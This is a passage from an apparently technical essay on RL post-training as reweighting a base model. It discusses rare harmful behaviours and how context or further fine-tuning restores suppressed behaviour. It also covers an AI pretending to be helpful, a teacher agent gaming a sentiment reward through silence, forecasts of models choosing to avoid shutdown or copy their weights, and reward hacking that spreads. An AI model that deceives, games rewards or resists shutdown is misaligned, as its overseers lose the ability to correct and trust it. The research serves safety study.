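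Qu tried this on strings of five digits. Operation F moves the first digit to the end, and operation G adds three to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F and then G to 47192 gives 71924 and then 01924. Each problem required two to four operations, with at least one F and one G. Qu gave three small models different supervised training and then the same 150 steps of GRPO, which rewarded only fully correct work. The table shows pass@64 on 150 held-out problems before and after RL.

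| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 100 combinations | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% | 0 → 0% |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3 → 38% | 2 → 24% | 9 → 55% |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0% | 0 → 50% | 0 → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18 → 48% | 63 → 99% | 7 → 32% |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89 → 100% | 99 → 100% | 53 → 97% |

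The fourth row is the most informative. All three models performed F and G almost perfectly when tested separately and never solved a held-out combination before RL, but only Gemma improved. Qu later checked the logs and found that Gemma had solved 6 of its 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those few successes were evidently enough for RL to strengthen the ability, which then extended to problems the model had never solved.

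A difference like this could explain why RL taught a model to combine skills in the experiment by Yuan, Chen and colleagues but not in *Select and Improve*. RL may need a model that occasionally combines its skills by chance.

The evidence for primitive coverage is weaker. After training on F and 300 combinations, the models still failed almost every test of G alone, yet they used G correctly in some solutions and improved with RL. Qu acknowledges that the experiments don't show that coverage predicts anything beyond what support predicts. As evidence for support, Bansal and colleagues found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL also had a higher pass@k afterwards. But better checkpoints would tend to stay better even if RL improved each by the same amount.

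None of these results establishes a limit for frontier reasoning models. The models in these experiments had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, and most runs lasted a few hundred steps. Developers of the strongest systems rarely release the pre-RL versions, so outsiders can't compare pass@k before and after RL.

### Which of these methods aim at a posterior?

Only some of these methods have a reweighted version of one fixed base model as their target.

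| Method | Target |
|---|---|
| Fixing the opening tokens | The base model conditioned on that opening |
| Sampling from a sharpened base model | A posterior with the base model's log-probability as the reward |
| RL with a KL penalty and a frozen reference | A posterior for each training prompt |
| RL with a renewed reference | A new posterior in each round |
| RL without a KL penalty | Any distribution over the top-scoring responses |
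| Supervised training, then RL with a penalty | A posterior from the newly trained model |
| Distillation | The teacher's distribution |

Yue and colleagues removed the KL penalty when they compared six RL algorithms, so the base model served only as a starting point. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from the solutions of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model had a higher pass@k than its base at every k tested, which is possible because its target came from another model.

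Supervised training before RL changes the prior, and this can matter more than the reweighting that follows. In Qu's experiment, Qwen3-1.7B could perform two operations separately but never combined them, and RL alone left its pass@1 at zero. Supervised training on 300 combinations raised pass@1 to 75 per cent, and RL then raised it to 99 per cent.

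## What happens to the base model's rare harmful behaviours?

Suppose a base model does something harmful in one response out of 1,000, and the reward for that behaviour is 5 lower than for everything else. At β = 1, reweighting multiplies the odds of the behaviour by exp(−5), or about 0.0067, so it falls to one response in 148,000. In ten million responses, the model would still produce about 67 harmful ones.

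Reducing a rare behaviour's frequency from p to q takes a reward gap of about β·log(p/q). Getting from one in 1,000 to one in ten million takes a gap of 9.2 at β = 1, or 0.92 at β = 0.1.

The figure of 67 is for a base model that misbehaves equally often on every prompt. Suppose instead that the behaviour appears on only one prompt in 990, but in 99 per cent of the responses to it. The overall rate is still one in 1,000. On the risky prompts, reweighting only lowers the odds of a harmful response from 99 to 0.67, so 40 per cent of responses to them are still harmful, or about 4,000 in every ten million responses overall.

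### Rewards for behaviour that raters seldom see

The outcome also depends heavily on the reward gap, which the reward model has to estimate. The table keeps the base rate at one in 1,000 on every prompt and β at 1.

| Reward compared with other responses | Frequency after reweighting | Cases in ten million |
|---|---|---|
| 5 lower | 1 in 148,000 | 67 |
| 3 lower | 1 in 20,000 | 500 |
| 1 lower | 1 in 2,700 | 3,700 |
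| Equal | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 2 higher | 1 in 136 | 73,000 |

Developers fit reward models to comparisons between sampled responses, and 100,000 comparisons contain at most 200,000 responses. A behaviour that occurs once in a million responses has only an 18 per cent chance of appearing among them. A behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 responses appears about 200 times, but if it takes 50 forms, raters see each form about four times.

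Four comparisons give little information about the size of the gap. Under the usual preference model, raters reject the harmful response 99.3 per cent of the time if the gap is 5, and 95.3 per cent of the time if it is 3. In both cases they will probably reject it all four times, but its posterior frequency is more than seven times higher with the smaller gap. If raters never saw a particular form of the behaviour, its score depends entirely on how the reward model generalises, and with the heavy-tailed errors discussed earlier, that score could be one of the highest. Testing the reward model on a fresh sample of the same size wouldn't help much, because that sample would contain equally few cases.

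### Failures too rare to train on

Even with a perfect reward, RL may not bring a rare behaviour down to its posterior frequency. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* that RL learns only from sampled responses, so it has fewer chances to penalise bad ones directly as training makes them rarer. If a behaviour occurred once in 148,000 responses, fewer than 1 per cent of batches of 1,000 would contain it.

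Leaving the behaviour alone also lowers the objective very little. At β = 1, a model that still misbehaved once in 1,000 responses but otherwise matched the posterior would score only 0.004 below the maximum, by the identity that links the objective to the distance from the posterior.

Zhao and colleagues showed the effect in a setting small enough for exact calculation. They trained DistilGPT2, a very small language model, to complete one short prompt with at most two tokens, and added up the probability of every completion containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard RL reduced this probability quickly at first and then very little.

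Their remedy is to train a second network that looks for bad responses. Its target is proportional to

π(y|x) · exp(−r(x,y)/τ),

where π is the current model and τ > 0 sets how strongly low rewards count. This is a posterior with the sign of the reward reversed. Training then lowers the main model's probability on the responses that the second network finds, alongside ordinary RL. In the small experiment, the probability of a bad completion kept falling and ended much lower, with almost no change in average reward.

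They also tried the method on chat models with 135 million and 1 billion parameters, counting a response as bad if its reward fell below a fixed threshold. The method gave a better trade-off between average performance and the frequency of bad responses, even though the main model received half as many updates as under the other methods. But the KL penalties were fairly strong, so that training could come close to convergence. With weaker penalties, the standard methods did better if they used their full number of updates. The reward model also defined which responses were bad, so the method can't find harmful responses to which the reward model gives high scores. The method also requires building a network that is good at producing harmful text, which somebody could steal or leak.

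### Forecasting from a small test

A behaviour that never appears in a test of 1,000 prompts may still appear when millions of people use the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates this risk by measuring how likely each test prompt is to produce the behaviour, even if the model's response is harmless. Some prompts are far riskier than others, and a few prompts often account for much of the risk.

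Let Q(n) be the probability of harmful behaviour that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that −log Q(n) roughly follows a power law for large n, so each tenfold increase in n multiplies −log Q(n) by about the same factor. Suppose Q(100) is one in a million and Q(1,000) is one in 10,000. Then −log₁₀ Q(n) falls from 6 to 4, and each further tenfold increase in n should again multiply it by two-thirds. The forecast is therefore a probability of about 1 in 460 for the worst prompt in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000.

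They fitted this law to the ten riskiest prompts in each test set. In one experiment, they used 100 to 1,000 requests for information about dangerous substances to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time and too low 34 per cent of the time. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts' scores, gave forecasts that were too low 72 per cent of the time. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts must have been badly wrong.

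The total risk can be high even when the risk from each prompt is low. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one is 86 per cent.

A second experiment varied a developer's instructions to a model and tested whether the model would choose to gain power, avoid shutdown or move its own weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of such a choice were off by 0.05 on average. The error rose to 0.14 on questions where no instruction in the test set had yet made the bad choice the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs the forecast. The experiment used multiple-choice questions, so the results may not apply when a model acts freely.

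All the forecasts assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts, and this assumption fails if users adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues also checked the forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, well short of the billions of queries that popular models receive.

### How context can restore a suppressed behaviour

A prompt can be risky because its text is evidence about what kind of text comes next. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, built a theory on this idea. They write the model's distribution over whole texts, prompts included, as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

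P = α·P₋ + (1 − α)·P₊.

The weight α may be tiny. But after the model reads a context s, Bayes' rule changes the odds of the ill-behaved component to

[α/(1 − α)] · [P₋(s)/P₊(s)].

A context that is much more typical of P₋ than of P₊ can therefore outweigh a small α.

Their theorem requires three assumptions: α is above zero, P₋ behaves badly on average after any context, and the components remain distinguishable. Distinguishable means that each further sentence typical of P₋ adds at least d nats, on average, to the logarithm of P₋(s)/P₊(s). If behaviour has a score from −1 to 1, and P₋ never averages above some negative number γ, then for any ε > 0 some context brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. The context needs at most about

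(1/d) · [log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences. With α at one in a million, d = 5 and ε = 0.1, that is 3.5 sentences. Making the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer adds only 1.4 sentences, because α enters through its logarithm. Best-of-N with N = 1,000 adds the same amount.

The theorem is less damaging to the exact posterior than it may seem, because the posterior applies the reward again to every prompt. If a context makes P₋ 99 times as likely as P₊ in the base model, a reward gap of 5 lowers those odds to 0.67 at β = 1 and makes P₋ negligible at β = 0.1. A context restores the behaviour only if it provides enough evidence to overcome both the small α and the penalty of gap/β nats. A trained network may not apply the penalty in contexts unlike those in training, and if the behaviour returns for that reason, it is an approximation error. The theorem doesn't apply if α is exactly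 zero, as it would be after a perfect yes/no filter.

The assumptions are also open to question. Wolf and colleagues point out that any distribution can be split into two components, so the theorem depends mainly on the assumption that the components are distinguishable. That assumption could fail if the well-behaved component contains many texts in which one person writes something vicious and another answers decently. Vicious text in the prompt would then be weak evidence for P₋. In a conversation, the model's own good replies are evidence for P₊, so the version of the theorem for conversations requires more text. The theorem also covers behaviour only in the next sentence, and it shows that harmful contexts exist but not how often ordinary users would write one.

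Wolf and colleagues could not extract the two components from a real model, so they fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to behave badly and used it as a substitute for P₋. Their estimates implied that about three sentences of context would change the original model's behaviour, which roughly matched what they observed. The estimated d was five times larger for the RLHF version than for the pretrained model. They conjecture that RLHF makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish, and so easier to bring back, though a comparison based on substitutes is weak evidence for this.

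### Does suppressed behaviour return after further training?

Fine-tuning examples can also be evidence for an ill-behaved component, and their effect lasts beyond one conversation. If a behaviour has odds of one to 148,000, raising them to even odds takes 11.9 nats of evidence. An ideal Bayesian learner would need 24 examples that each provide half a nat.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose that models are "elastic", meaning that further training tends to pull them back towards their pretraining distribution. They treat a language model as a compressor of its training data and prove that adding a small amount of new data worsens compression of each older dataset in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data is a thousand times larger than the alignment data, compression of the alignment data worsens roughly a thousand times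 more. The proof assumes a particular distribution of text probabilities and that the model learns all the data together, whereas in practice fine-tuning comes last.

In their main experiment, they trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of safe answers or positive film reviews and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the initial training started out better but deteriorated faster and ended up worse. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

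A second experiment compared checkpoints from a single fine-tuning run. Training a later checkpoint on an earlier one's outputs gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons. Ji and colleagues interpret this as resistance to alignment, but the smallest difference was 0.0002, and a lower loss may only mean that the earlier checkpoint's outputs were easier to predict.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that the rebound works in both directions. Models trained to misbehave returned to normal after a few steps on benign data. They also reversed the training until a model's behaviour matched the original baseline, and then repeated the first training. The longer the first training had lasted, the faster the model relearned, even though the models had behaved alike just before the repeat. A pull towards pretraining doesn't explain this difference.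 The result also means that a misaligned model can pass behavioural tests after repair and still relapse quickly.

Their theory predicts that narrow training makes alignment less durable. Let p be the share of aligned responses, and let a and b be the probabilities of each next token among aligned and unaligned responses. In the simplest version of the theory, with no token common to both groups, the pull on p is proportional to

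−p·Σa² + (1 − p)·Σb².

Σa² is 1 if every aligned response opens with the same word and 0.1 if ten openings are equally common. With p = 0.9 and ten equally common unaligned openings, the pull away from alignment is about eleven times as strong with one aligned opening as with ten.

The experiments matched this prediction. Among equally safe models, those trained on a fixed refusal template lost their safety faster than those trained on varied answers, even when the later training data was general instructions unrelated to safety. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* (2026) also finds that continued fine-tuning easily erodes fixed refusals. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) applies the elastic account to individual training examples, and argues that those furthest from the aligned model's predictions do the most to revive old behaviour.

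Both main studies used supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show whether alignment by RL is equally easy to reverse. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) gives preliminary evidence that RL alignment is more durable. After harmful fine-tuning, a model trained with RL to show beneficial traits lost 0.31 on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, while the pre-RL version lost 0.35. The paper reports a larger advantage on broader tests of alignment. However, the comparison can't show whether rewarding beneficial traits mattered or any long RL run would have had the same effect.

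These results don't fit simple Bayesian updating well. A Bayesian learner with more evidence for good behaviour should need more evidence to abandon it. Ji and colleagues found the opposite, and Huang and colleagues found that the length of the first training had little effect on how quickly it could be undone.

### Helpful, or pretending to be helpful

A reward can also fail to distinguish between two characters that write the same responses. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats a pretrained model as a predictor of text that many kinds of author could have written. Training it to be helpful might condition it on the author being a very helpful AI, or on the author being an AI that is pretending to be helpful. Both would earn the same reward, so the prior would determine which is more likely after training.

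Suppose the base model writes as a helpful character 10 per cent of the time, as a pretender 0.1 per cent of the time, and as various unhelpful characters the rest of the time. Reweighting that removes the unhelpful characters leaves the helpful character 100 times as likely as the pretender. The pretender's share therefore rises from one response in 1,000 to about one in 100.

The posterior formula describes responses, not characters. If both characters write the same answer to a training prompt, the formula counts it as one response. The difference between the characters matters only on other prompts where they would respond differently. Applying the odds between them to those prompts requires assuming that the network infers a hidden author and, throughout training, updates its probabilities for who that author is.

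Under that assumption, small slips would add up. Suppose the pretender gives itself away once in 10,000 responses, and each slip lowers its reward by 5, with β = 1. One prompt lowers its odds by only 0.01%, but 100,000 independent prompts lower them about 20,000-fold. If the pretender never slipped during training, its odds would not fall.

Researchers disagree about whether training works like this. The proof by Korbak and colleagues covers only the distribution over texts, not what the network computes internally. *Conditioning Predictive Models* treats it as uncertain whether RLHF produces a conditioned predictor or something else, such as an agent with goals of its own. It cites mode collapse as a systematic departure from the Bayesian limit and warns that there may be more dangerous ones.

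Even if the analogy holds, it may be hard to tell what a reward conditions on. A reward for beautiful images could condition on the world being more beautiful, on the raters' particular tastes, or on the author wanting the raters' approval. *Conditioning Predictive Models* suggests asking people for the probability that a response has some definite property, and using the logarithm of that probability as the reward. At β = 1, this gives the literal Bayesian update described earlier, but it can't distinguish two characters whose responses look the same to the people judging them.

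### Closeness to an imitator as a safety guarantee

A KL limit restricts how far training can amplify a rare behaviour. If the base model shows the behaviour once in a million responses, each divergence allows at most the following frequency.

| KL divergence from the base model (nats) | Highest possible frequency |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1 in 4,400 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 76% |

An aligned model can be close to the base model without being close to the people the base model imitates. Pretraining minimises KL(people‖base), which is large when the base model gives too little probability to things people write. If the base model does something once in a million responses that people never do, this divergence grows by only a millionth of a nat. Pretraining therefore does little to remove such behaviour, and RL can then amplify it within the limits above.

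Cohen and colleagues base the theorem mentioned earlier on an ideal Bayesian predictor, which considers every program that could explain the data and gives shorter ones more weight. For any program that predicts the trusted people well, a slightly longer one makes the same predictions until something unprecedented happens, then switches to pursuing reward. Past data can't distinguish the two programs, so only the prior separates them, as with the helpful AI and the pretender. If the switch takes 30 extra bits to describe, the longer program keeps at least 2⁻³⁰ of the shorter one's weight, and a policy that follows it diverges from the predictor by about 21 nats.

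That penalty doesn't depend on how long the policy then runs. More training data doesn't help much either. With more data, the simplest events are no longer new, so the trigger takes longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the description's length grows extraordinarily slowly.

Their experiment used a milder case. An agent played a teacher in a conversation and earned reward when the student's replies had positive sentiment. Mixtral, the base model, wrote the student's replies and was also the reference for the KL limit. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a limit of 20 nats for the whole conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing too. Most of the agent's divergence from Mixtral came at the start, because once the conversation had fallen silent, Mixtral predicted more silence.

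With 10 nats, the agent did this only some of the time. GPT-3.5 preferred the base model's teaching in 85 per cent of comparisons with the 10-nat agents and 89 per cent with the 20-nat agents. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, the agents were silent at least as often, although the divergence per token was lower. Developers who monitor only the divergence per token could therefore miss a complete change of behaviour.

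With an allowance of 10 nats, an agent can always do something that the base model does in only one of 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would stay silent while a student said things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agent was further from real teachers than from the model that imitated them. However, the theorem concerns conduct much more harmful than silence.

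Cohen and colleagues propose using a more cautious imitator as the reference. It would give each action the lowest probability that any still-plausible explanation of the trusted people's behaviour gives it. If one of those explanations is correct, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the trusted people do, so a system that stays close to the imitator stays at least as close to them. When the explanations disagree, the probabilities sum to less than one, and the system asks a person for help with the remaining probability. Cohen and colleagues had no practical way to compute such an imitator for a language model.

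## Does it work better to change the base model itself?

Developers can change the base model by changing the text it learns from. This could help with flaws that the reward doesn't detect, because responses with equal reward keep the same odds relative to each other as in the base model.

### How each change alters the prior

Developers can remove documents from the training text, label text by quality, or add text that shows the behavior they want. Suppose a network learns its training distribution perfectly. Let D(d) be the share of document d in the training text, and let b(d) be 1 if the document is acceptable and 0 if it isn't. If developers remove the unacceptable documents before training, the network learns the distribution D(d)·b(d)/Z, where Z is the total share of acceptable documents. This is the yes/no posterior described earlier, applied to documents instead of responses.

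Labelling the training text produces the same distribution as filtering it. In this method, called conditional training, the developer puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each passage, and the network learns to predict the text that follows each marker. When the model is in use, the developer supplies the "good" marker. By Bayes' rule, the text that follows then has probability D(d)·P(good|d)/P(good). In practice the two methods differ because only the labelled network has learned from the bad text. The filtered network's response to a harmful prompt therefore depends entirely on how it generalises.

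Adding text has very uneven effects across prompts. If the added text S makes up a share ε of the total, its weight in the model's response to a prompt x is

ε·S(x) / [ε·S(x) + (1 − ε)·D(x)].

If ε is 1 per cent and the prompt is a thousand times more typical of the added text than of ordinary text, the added text has a weight of 91 per cent. A small addition can therefore determine the model's behaviour in situations that web text seldom describes, while hardly affecting its behaviour elsewhere.

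### Labels or removal?

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak, Shi and colleagues made an early comparison of labelling and removal. They pretrained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to prevent toxic language, leaks of personal information and badly formatted Python code. Automatic scorers rated each sentence or line of code.

Labelling gave the best overall balance between preventing bad text and preserving ability. It cut the average toxicity score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering was best or second best at preventing bad text on every task, but on two of the three it moved the model furthest from GPT-3, the researchers' standard of general ability.

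They also tried reward-weighted regression, which multiplies the training loss for each sentence by exp(r/β). In the ideal case, this produces exactly the posterior, with an ordinary pretrained model as the prior. In practice, it reduced bad text only slightly and considerably damaged general ability, possibly because uneven weights make the network learn mainly from part of its data, whereas labelling uses every sentence fully.

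To test whether starting early matters, the researchers took ordinary models halfway or nine tenths of the way through pretraining and used feedback only from then on. The score for leaking personal information was 0.0013 with labels throughout, 0.0018 with feedback in the second half and 0.0023 with feedback in the last tenth. The fully labelled model took ten rounds of automated attacks to reach the score that a model with late feedback reached after one.

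The experiment doesn't show whether the effect lasts, because the models didn't go through ordinary post-training afterwards. It also leaves out RL with a KL penalty, which the researchers tried and dropped because it did worse than supervised fine-tuning.

### Does the effect outlast later training?

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested models after post-training. They pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of text, gave them all ordinary instruction and safety training, and then fine-tuned them on school mathematics. The table shows how often the final models complied with harmful requests.

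| Pretraining text | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest documents | 43.8% |
| With risky documents rewritten to explain the dangers | 33.6% |
| With examples of refusals as well | 25.1% |
| With moral education as well | 20.0% |
| With labels on harmful passages as well | about 8% |

Before the mathematics training, all the models complied with almost no harmful requests, so a test straight after post-training would not have shown the difference. Labels also had to come early in training. When the researchers introduced them only in instruction tuning, the final compliance rate was about 30 per cent.

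Changing the prior early may not explain the whole gain. The added refusals resemble ordinary safety training, and the models were trained on far more of them than normal post-training includes. The effect also lasted through only one kind of further training, on harmless mathematics. The paper mentions a modest increase in needless refusals, but its test on 300 harmless requests found no increase.

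### Removing dangerous knowledge

Removing documents seems to work better when the aim is to keep particular facts out of a model. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens after removing documents about dangerous biology. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, which was 8 to 9 per cent of the total. Scores on unrelated knowledge didn't fall.

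They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models still resisted after 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the existing post-training safeguards could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid one of those safeguards but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. The researchers didn't give the models ordinary instruction tuning, so these results concern resistance to tampering. The filter gave no protection when the prompt contained the dangerous information.

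Anthropic's experiment found a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to remove text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing gives 25. They describe this as a 33 per cent reduction because the model lost a third of its margin above chance. General ability didn't drop significantly. They left the effects of later fine-tuning to future work.

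According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI reported that it had already used such filtering to remove hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the pretraining data of its open-weights model.

### Must a model know bad behaviour to avoid it?

The second row of the table above supports a common objection to filtering, which is that a model that has never seen harmful text may not learn to recognise and reject it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly found that adding more toxic text to the pretraining of 1-billion-parameter models made the base models more toxic but also made the toxicity easier to remove. After the researchers steered the models' internal activations away from toxicity, the models that had seen toxic text had a better balance of low toxicity and general ability.

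O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the objection applies to tendencies but not to precise knowledge. A model can build an insult from ordinary words, so it can still insult people even if insults are removed from its training text. A laboratory procedure is much harder to reconstruct from unrelated text. This fits the earlier results on abilities, where RL achieved little when the base model almost never produced a correct solution.

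Even so, a developer would want a model to refuse questions about the subject it knows nothing about. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this with medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. They removed individual medical tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. At 1.8 billion parameters, the filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. Filtering whole documents produced a model that matched an unfiltered one trained with about one-thirtieth of the computation.

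They then trained the models to chat and to refuse medical questions. The model trained without medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, but did not refuse other requests notably more often. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

Rathi and Radford think the successful model learned to distinguish familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. That distinction is enough for refusing a whole subject, but their filtered models had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. Filtering would therefore have a drawback for a developer who wants a model to answer some questions in a dangerous field and refuse others. Toxicity is even harder to handle this way, because toxic sentences consist mostly of familiar words.

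### Text about well-behaved AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories and articles about AI systems affect how a model behaves when it plays an AI assistant. They pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models on nearly the same text. For one model, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For two others, about 1 per cent of the text was synthetic documents in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose well (for one model) or badly (for the other).

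The test posed dilemmas with two possible actions, such as whether to make a successor system loyal to its developers' goals or to the model's own. The researchers had generated an average of about 2,800 documents of each kind for each question in the first set, and none for the second set. The table shows how often the base models chose the bad action.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
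|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

After both models had the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and were prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model chose badly on 34 per cent of the first set and the model with the good examples on 9 per cent. The ratio between their odds of choosing badly fell from about eight to about five. Reweighting both models identically would leave this ratio unchanged on any single question, but the ratio computed from averages over thousands of questions could still change.

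The effect therefore lasted through ordinary post-training, and Tice and colleagues report that it also persisted through harmless fine-tuning. They didn't test RL, and had the resources for only one training run for each mixture. Choosing between two written options is also much easier than behaving well during a long task. The model trained on text about badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary model after post-training, which again suggests that bad examples can be useful.

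Adding the good examples only in the last 1 per cent of training worked nearly as well in this experiment, giving a final rate of 15.2 per cent, compared with 13.2 per cent when they were added throughout pretraining. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. They inserted short first-person comments, in which an assistant judged the text by a written set of values, into about a tenth of the documents. They trained 3-billion-parameter models with these comments either throughout pretraining or only at the end, then gave all the models the same supervised fine-tuning.

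Adding the comments late was enough to make the models resist attacks, but only adding them early changed which values the models put first and improved their choices in unfamiliar dilemmas. In those dilemmas, the advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in a smaller experiment and about 19 in the main one. The two studies may disagree because Tice and colleagues wrote their documents around situations like those in the test, while Minder and colleagues tested dilemmas that their comments didn't target. Minder and colleagues also found smaller benefits when the fine-tuning examples didn't match the character in the comments.

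A deeper problem with stories in which an AI behaves well is that the AI could be only pretending, as in the earlier example of two characters who write the same responses. Stories in which the AI passes up chances to misbehave that it could get away with are some evidence against pretence, but a patient enough pretender would pass them up too.

### When later training points the other way

The most discouraging results come from Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*. They continued pretraining models of up to 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers who assign ships to trade routes. In some models' documents the dispatchers followed a charter of rules, and in others' they maximised profit. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice.

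When the motives later conflicted, the largest model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time if it had been trained on 190 million tokens of text about the charter. But replacing 164 of the fine-tuning examples, or 2 per cent, with choices that put profit above the charter reduced this to 13 per cent.

This is roughly what Bayes' rule would predict. Examples that fit both motives equally well leave the odds between them at their prior value. Suppose a charter-follower would break the rules for profit once in 20 choices, and a profit-seeker 19 times in 20. Each example of breaking the rules for profit then favours the profit-seeking motive by ln 19, or about 2.9 nats, and 164 of them favour it by about 480 nats. Almost no prior could outweigh that, so a better prior helps mainly where later training provides no evidence or ambiguous evidence.

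The change was also hard to detect in conversation, because the model discussed and endorsed the charter about as often after the conflicting examples as before. RL also weakened the effect of the documents. In a separate test with a 26-billion-parameter model that answered without written reasoning, the documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points after RL on the same task.

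Models that learn to cheat on their training tasks during RL sometimes start to misbehave in other ways. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this by further training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 synthetic documents. The documents presented such cheating as compatible with good behaviour, on the grounds that it helps developers find flaws in their tests. The training didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour. Tice and colleagues' much earlier intervention also failed to prevent this kind of spread.

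### What it costs

Retraining a base model takes a lot of computation. Each of the main models in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, and frontier models take far more. Filtering the training data adds little to this. O'Brien and colleagues' classifier used less than 1 per cent as much computation as training, because a simple word list had already cleared most documents.

The effect on ability varies. Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples lowered average benchmark scores by 2 to 4 points, and one version of the model fell from 66 to 55 per cent on a test of physical common sense. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found that starting safety measures earlier didn't clearly reduce ability and may have increased it. Removing harmful text entirely is riskier because it also removes useful facts. Rewriting or labelling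 documents keeps more of those facts, but Chen, Tucker and colleagues point out that a model trained on labelled documents still learns the dangerous material, which an attacker might extract.

Filters also make mistakes, some of them biased. If a filter wrongly removes 30 per cent of harmless text about a minority religion and 5 per cent of similar text about other religions, the minority religion's share relative to the others falls by about a quarter, and a reward that doesn't depend on religion will preserve that change. Removing individual tokens reduces such losses but doesn't correct a biased classifier.

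A filter's accuracy on a test set doesn't reliably predict how well it will work. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier that did best on synthetic documents failed to reduce hazardous knowledge when the researchers used it as a second check on real documents. To find out whether a filter works, a developer has to train at least a small model on the filtered text and test it.

### Cheaper ways to change the prior

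Since π0 is usually the supervised fine-tuned model, another round of fine-tuning changes the prior directly. This works well for behaviour that a developer can demonstrate. In the dispatcher experiment, models that had not been trained on text about the charter still fully learned the rules shown in their fine-tuning examples. For two rules that the examples left out, pretraining on text about the charter raised compliance from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a 27-billion-parameter one, which is still too low to rely on.

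Later training can easily undo fine-tuning, as the comparison of early and late labels showed. Inserting documents near the end of pretraining is a compromise. It takes a small fraction of the compute of a full pretraining run, and a developer can repeat it on an existing base model until the result is satisfactory.

A developer can also choose a different base model. Qwen and Llama kept different balances between truth and tact even after the same preference training, so switching can make a lasting difference. It takes little work beyond testing the candidates, but the developer also gets all the new model's other traits. The tests work best after a trial round of supervised fine-tuning, because raw pretrained models often answer too erratically to show their biases.

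### When is it better to change the reward?

Changing the reward is usually better when raters or a checker can recognise the flaw in a single response and the flaw appears often enough to turn up in training. Tice and colleagues reduced the odds of a bad choice eightfold in their base model. Achieving the same reduction through the reward would take a difference of only β·ln 8, or 0.21 at β = 0.1. Under the usual preference model, this corresponds to raters choosing the good action 55 per cent of the time.

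A reward can also depend on context. Profanity may suit a character in a novel but not a reply to a customer, and removing it from the pretraining text would make it less likely in both. If the developer's standards change, a new reward requires at most another round of post-training, while a new pretraining corpus requires training the model again from scratch.

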